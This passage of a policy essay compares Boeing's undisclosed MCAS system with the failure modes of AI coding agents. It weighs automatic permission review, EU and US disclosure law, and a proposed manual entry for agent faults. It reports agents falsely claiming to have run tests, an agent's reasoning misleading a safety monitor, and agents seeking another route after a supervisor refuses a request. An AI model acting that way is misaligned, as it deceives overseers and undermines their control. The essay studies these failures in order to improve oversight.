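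The test used only 52 actions, from real sessions in which an agent had gone too far. The finished system let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. More information about the agent would not have corrected that mistake. A human supervisor would often have known whether they had agreed, because they know what they meant.

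A person might also make better use of an agent's reasoning than this program did. In the evaluation incidents, the agent's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor about Mythos 5 but probably helped it catch the research model.

Automatic review does much better than people at catching obvious dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that paid testers saw. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. A program can probably recognise such commands more easily than it can recognise that an agent has misunderstood its task. But for these commands, a supervisor would gain more from a good automatic block than from a fuller explanation.

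### Which kinds of information help

The value of information depends on how much time the person has. The table tentatively ranks the four kinds of information that the three views disagree about. The ranking relies on a few flights and a few studies of agents, so further experiments could easily change it.

| Kind of information | With seconds to act | When reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Most useful, if short and practised | Useful for repairing the damage |
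| Alerts | Most useful, if they identify the fault and say what to do | Useful for finding where to look |
| That a behaviour exists, and what triggers it | Useful, if learned beforehand | Most useful |
| Model internals | Of little use | Useful to a specialist with a specific question |

When a person has only seconds to act, a procedure can work even if they don't know the cause of the problem, as it did on October 28. But they need to know the procedure's limits in advance. Cutting the power to the stabilizer's motor worked much better before the aircraft had gained speed. Similarly, if a supervisor refuses one request, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. A supervisor who wants it to give up the whole approach has to say so or stop the agent.

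Alerts should come with procedures because each is weak without the other. The AOA Disagree alert came with no action to take, and the requests in Yan's experiment gave no sign that anything was wrong. A better request might show that the agent is about to delete a folder outside the project and that no backup exists. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that cannot.

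Once an emergency has begun, it is too late to learn what triggers a behaviour, but someone who already knows can make sense of the alerts and may find a remedy that the procedure leaves out. MCAS activated only when the flaps were up, so the pilots of flight 610 could have stopped it by extending them.

Internals come last because hardly anyone could interpret them in time. But a developer could use them to build an alert, such as one that appears when a model represents doubt about something it is stating as fact. The supervisor would then benefit from the internals without seeing them, if the alert was accurate enough for people to keep trusting it.

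An agent can wait for approval, so its supervisor need not decide as quickly as a pilot, but in practice many supervisors hurry anyway. One practitioner in the interviews complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another said that with three hours left before a deadline he would read nothing and just test whether the result worked. Information that takes a minute to read is unlikely to help them.

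Someone reviewing an agent's work afterwards has more time but also more material, and needs to know what to look for. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some experienced developers treated passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct. If these developers knew that their agent sometimes reported running tests it had not run, they could check the action log to see whether the tests had been run. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

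A general warning seems to help less. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The label gave them a reason to worry but no indication of where a mistake might be.

Raw reasoning and internals become more useful when the log records what an agent did but not why. Most reviewers have the simpler job of finding the damage, repairing it and keeping it from happening again. About half of the survey's respondents already set limits on their agents before work begins. Knowing which actions an agent is prone to take, and in what circumstances, would help them choose those limits before anyone had to react in seconds.

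## What developers must tell the people who run their systems

A short account of how an agent tends to fail would help the person supervising it. Since the MAX crashes, US law has required aircraft manuals to describe systems like MCAS, but none of the main AI laws now in force in the European Union or the United States guarantees an agent's supervisor anything as specific.

### What aviation changed

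After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff concluded in a draft review that Boeing had broken no rule in what it told the agency about MCAS. Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure requirements are now in the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. They apply to makers of large aircraft, even when the aircraft is a new version of an old model, as the MAX was.

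The maker must give the FAA:

- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can operate critical controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew
- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle
- any failure the maker expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the regulations if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of these systems, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

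MCAS would have fallen under every item except the one on the autopilot and throttle. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) describes the MAX investigations as the background to the law, which explains the close match.

Aircraft makers must give the information to the FAA even where the agency has delegated certification work to the maker's employees. At least four such employees at Boeing had known about the ten-second reaction in the simulator. Makers must also report any discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have submitted. This requirement would have covered the redesign of MCAS in March 2016.

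Most of these duties are owed to the regulator, but one provision concerns what pilots are told. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe any system that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, and include procedures for crews to follow if it fails or behaves abnormally. An official can therefore no longer agree to remove such a system from the manual on the grounds that pilots are unlikely to notice it.

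A maker that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing stood to lose nearly $400 million under its Southwest contract if pilots needed simulator training, so one fine would have been a small deterrent. The FAA's power to refuse or revoke an aircraft's certificate is a much stronger deterrent. The agency must also revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a maker's behalf. But the fine and the licence revocation apply only to knowing violations, and the person negotiating the manual for Boeing may not have known about the redesign.

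In January 2024 the FAA proposed regulations to carry out the law. Makers of aircraft already in service would have 90 days after a final rule took effect to submit anything they knew but had not yet disclosed. The FAA expected little extra cost, because makers already submitted much of this information under older rules. One of those rules, from about 1970, requires a maker to report certain failures and defects within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day.

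The conditions for the MAX's return helped pilots more directly. In November 2020, the FAA required new software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too high. US airlines had to add revised procedures to their flight manuals and train their pilots in a full flight simulator, with exercises that included a falsely high angle-of-attack reading on takeoff and the use of the manual trim wheel. The airlines could not carry passengers on the aircraft until they had met these conditions, so they had to pass the information on to their pilots, which Southwest had not done with the slides it received about MCAS.

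### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to these aviation rules. It calls the company responsible for an AI system the "provider", so Anthropic would be the provider of Claude Code. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would normally not count as high-risk, though an agent that ranks job applications usually would.

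The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must include the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the measures for human oversight, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions would have to describe a system that behaved like MCAS. It is less clear how much they would have to include about a fault that only wastes time or loses files.

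*Article 14* requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider supplies the system to the deployer and need not send the supervisors anything directly.

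Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system, but this duty protects the people affected by the system and doesn't require employers to tell supervisors how the system fails.

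This arrangement is sensible because the deployer knows who its supervisors are and what they do. It also means that information passes through the deployer before it reaches them, and the deployer could train them but leave out the one fault that matters. In practice, though, a deployer would find it hard to use a system according to its instructions without showing supervisors the relevant parts.

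Regulators may struggle to tell whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) divides the oversight requirement into smaller ones, such as that supervisors understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a training course took place than to determine whether it changed how people respond to an approval request.

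The Act's logging rules have a similar weakness. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from oversight that nobody exercises. Such a log might show that an agent deleted a folder with a supervisor's approval, but not whether the supervisor understood the request.

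These high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered through product-safety law. The EU's reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance costs had risen. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

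### What the EU requires now

The main duty a deployer already has to the supervisor of an ordinary coding agent is weak. Article 4 of the Act requires providers and deployers to support "AI literacy" among staff who operate AI for them. Until July 2026, they had to try to ensure a sufficient level of it. The amendments removed this requirement, partly to ease the burden on smaller companies, and made clear that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A deployer could probably comply by giving staff a general course on the limits of AI that never mentioned the agent they were using.

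Companies that build on someone else's model have a stronger claim to information about it. Since August 2, 2025, *Article 53* of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, to document them. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, can request documents on how a developer trained and tested its model and what the evaluations found. Developers must also give companies that put the model into their own systems enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets.

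*Annex XII* lists the minimum information those companies must receive. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, its release date and licence, its number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and, where applicable, information about its training data. The list does not include known faults or test results. A good understanding of a model's limitations arguably requires some account of how it fails, but a developer could supply every item on the list without mentioning that its model sometimes falsely reports that it has run tests.

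Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on their models, according to ETO Agora's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. When a company buys a finished agent, the agent's maker receives this information, and Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the maker to pass it on to the buyer. Most open-weight models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

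According to the European Commission, another part of the Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but an agent's supervisor already knows this.

The AI Office has more power than a voluntary auditor. Under the July amendments, it supervises most systems where the same company makes both the model and the product built on it. It can order a company to explain its system and provide access to it, and it can fine violations. It must also publish its decisions against companies, so a person supervising an agent might learn something from one, though probably long after first encountering the fault.

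### What US measures require

The United States has relied on state laws and voluntary federal commitments. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as in the aircraft law.

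New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar structure but allows 72 hours for incident reports. Supervisors can read whatever these laws require developers to publish online. But the laws mainly cover catastrophes, which California's defines roughly as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that reports a failed test as passed would fall far below that threshold.

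Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by its board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats, and models gaining access to systems they should not reach. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board and that the accord creates no new legal requirements.

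Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An outside firm should be more independent than the Boeing employees who certified parts of the MAX on the FAA's behalf, but it will report to the company that hired it, while those employees had a duty to a regulator.

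| Measure | Who receives the information | What must reach the pilot or supervisor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft disclosure law | FAA | A description and procedures in the manuals | In force |
| Conditions for the MAX's return | Airlines and pilots | Revised procedures and simulator training | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Deployers and authorities | Training, and a system they can understand and stop | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
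| EU rules for general-purpose models | Companies building on the model; AI Office on request | Nothing | In force since August 2025 |
| EU duty on AI literacy | Staff who operate AI | Support for general literacy | In force, weakened in July 2026 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The public and state authorities | Nothing sent directly | SB 53 since January 2026; RAISE from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Company's own team, auditor and board | Nothing | Voluntary |

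### What developers publish about agents

Developers often publish more than the law requires. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of what is known about individual agents, includes some details that a supervisor could use. For example, the user can stop the agent at any time, and by default it can write only to the folder where it was started and its subfolders. A supervisor who knew this could start it in a folder containing nothing irreplaceable.

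The entry contains much less about how the agent fails. For safety evaluations, it refers readers to a section on "agentic misuse" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Misuse means using an agent to cause harm, but a supervisor also needs to know how the agent might fail when used properly. For outside testing, the entry cites a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Both sets of results are about the model, but Claude Code can run on any Claude model, and the harness also affects how an agent behaves.

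Some of the entry is already out of date. It says that users can see summarised reasoning and must give permission before the system runs commands or edits files. Neither is now the default, so anyone who relied on the entry would expect to see and approve more than they do.

System cards can describe ordinary failures much more frankly. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the model had claimed testing it hadn't done, which a supervisor could act on. But the card is 319 pages long, and the person who reviews an agent's work at the end of the day has little reason to open it.

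### Writing the missing manual entry

Boeing could have described the original MCAS in four lines. The table shows an illustrative entry for MCAS next to one for the false claims of testing reported in Anthropic's system card.

| | MCAS | Claims of tests that never took place |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Moves the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees without a command, and can do so repeatedly | Reports that it has tested its work from end to end when it has not |
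| When it acts | In manual flight with the flaps fully up, if one sensor reads a high angle of attack, even falsely | Possible whenever the agent reports on its own work |
| How failure looks | The nose drops again five seconds after the pilot stops it; the column may shake, and airspeed and altitude readings may disagree | A confident summary, but no matching test in the action log, or one that failed or covered only part of the work |
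| What to do | Use the switches on the control wheel to bring the stabilizer back, then cut power to its motor and leave it off | Find the test in the log before accepting the work; if it is missing or incomplete, run it yourself |

The line about the flaps might have helped the crew of Lion Air flight 610, and the advice to bring the stabilizer back first might have helped the Ethiopian crew. Pilots would still have needed to practise the procedure, but they would have known what it was for.

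The agent's entry is weakest on when the fault occurs. Boeing's engineers could state exactly when MCAS would activate because they had programmed the conditions. Anthropic would have to run its model on many tasks and record how often, and in what circumstances, it makes false claims. It might find that they are more common after a long session or a failed test, and supervisors would then know when to look for them. A developer can do this work much better than its customers can, and could report the result in one sentence.

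The advice on what to do is useful because a supervisor can follow it without understanding the model or guessing when it is being dishonest. A deployer could build the check into its harness, with a hook that blocks a release unless the log contains a successful test. Only the deployer knows where its logs are and which tests matter, so it would have to write part of the entry.

Such an entry would also need a date and the names of the model and harness it describes. Newer models may make false claims less often or in a different form, so a supervisor relying on an old entry could be looking for the wrong thing.

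### Objections to requiring such entries

The EU's decision to postpone its rules shows that governments take the cost of disclosure seriously. The expensive part is finding and testing faults, which AI developers already do for their system cards. Writing short entries on the few that matter to supervisors should cost little by comparison, even though developers would have to revise each entry for every new version and they release models far more often than Boeing releases aircraft. The FAA made a similar point about its own proposal, which would require makers of existing aircraft to submit only what they already knew.

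A more serious worry is that attackers could exploit published weaknesses. Nobody outside an aircraft could have used a description of MCAS to bring it down, but attackers could use a description of the text that tricks an agent into ignoring its limits against every company that runs the agent. A developer could repair such a weakness before publishing it, or tell deployers which permissions to restrict without revealing how the attack works. But an agent's habit of overstating its tests causes harm without any attacker, and supervisors can guard against it only if they know about it.

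People may also ignore the entries, since many supervisors of agents already skim what they are shown. This is a strong objection to long system cards and general warnings, but a weaker one to a few lines that appear when the agent claims to have finished testing. People would probably start to ignore those lines too if they appeared every time. If a deployer turns an entry into an automatic check, only one person needs to read it.

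The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can list all of an agent's faults in advance. The FAA requires that a failure that could destroy an aircraft be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this, engineers must identify the ways a system can fail and estimate how often each will happen. No one can do that for a model whose behaviour comes from training. A list of known faults might also make supervisors careless about the rest, much as a manual that described the AOA Disagree alert could lead pilots to assume the sensors agreed whenever the alert did not appear.

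This is a good reason to keep limits and backups as well as entries in the manual, but it doesn't justify withholding the faults a developer has found. Boeing could have told pilots about MCAS without having a complete list of the MAX's possible faults.
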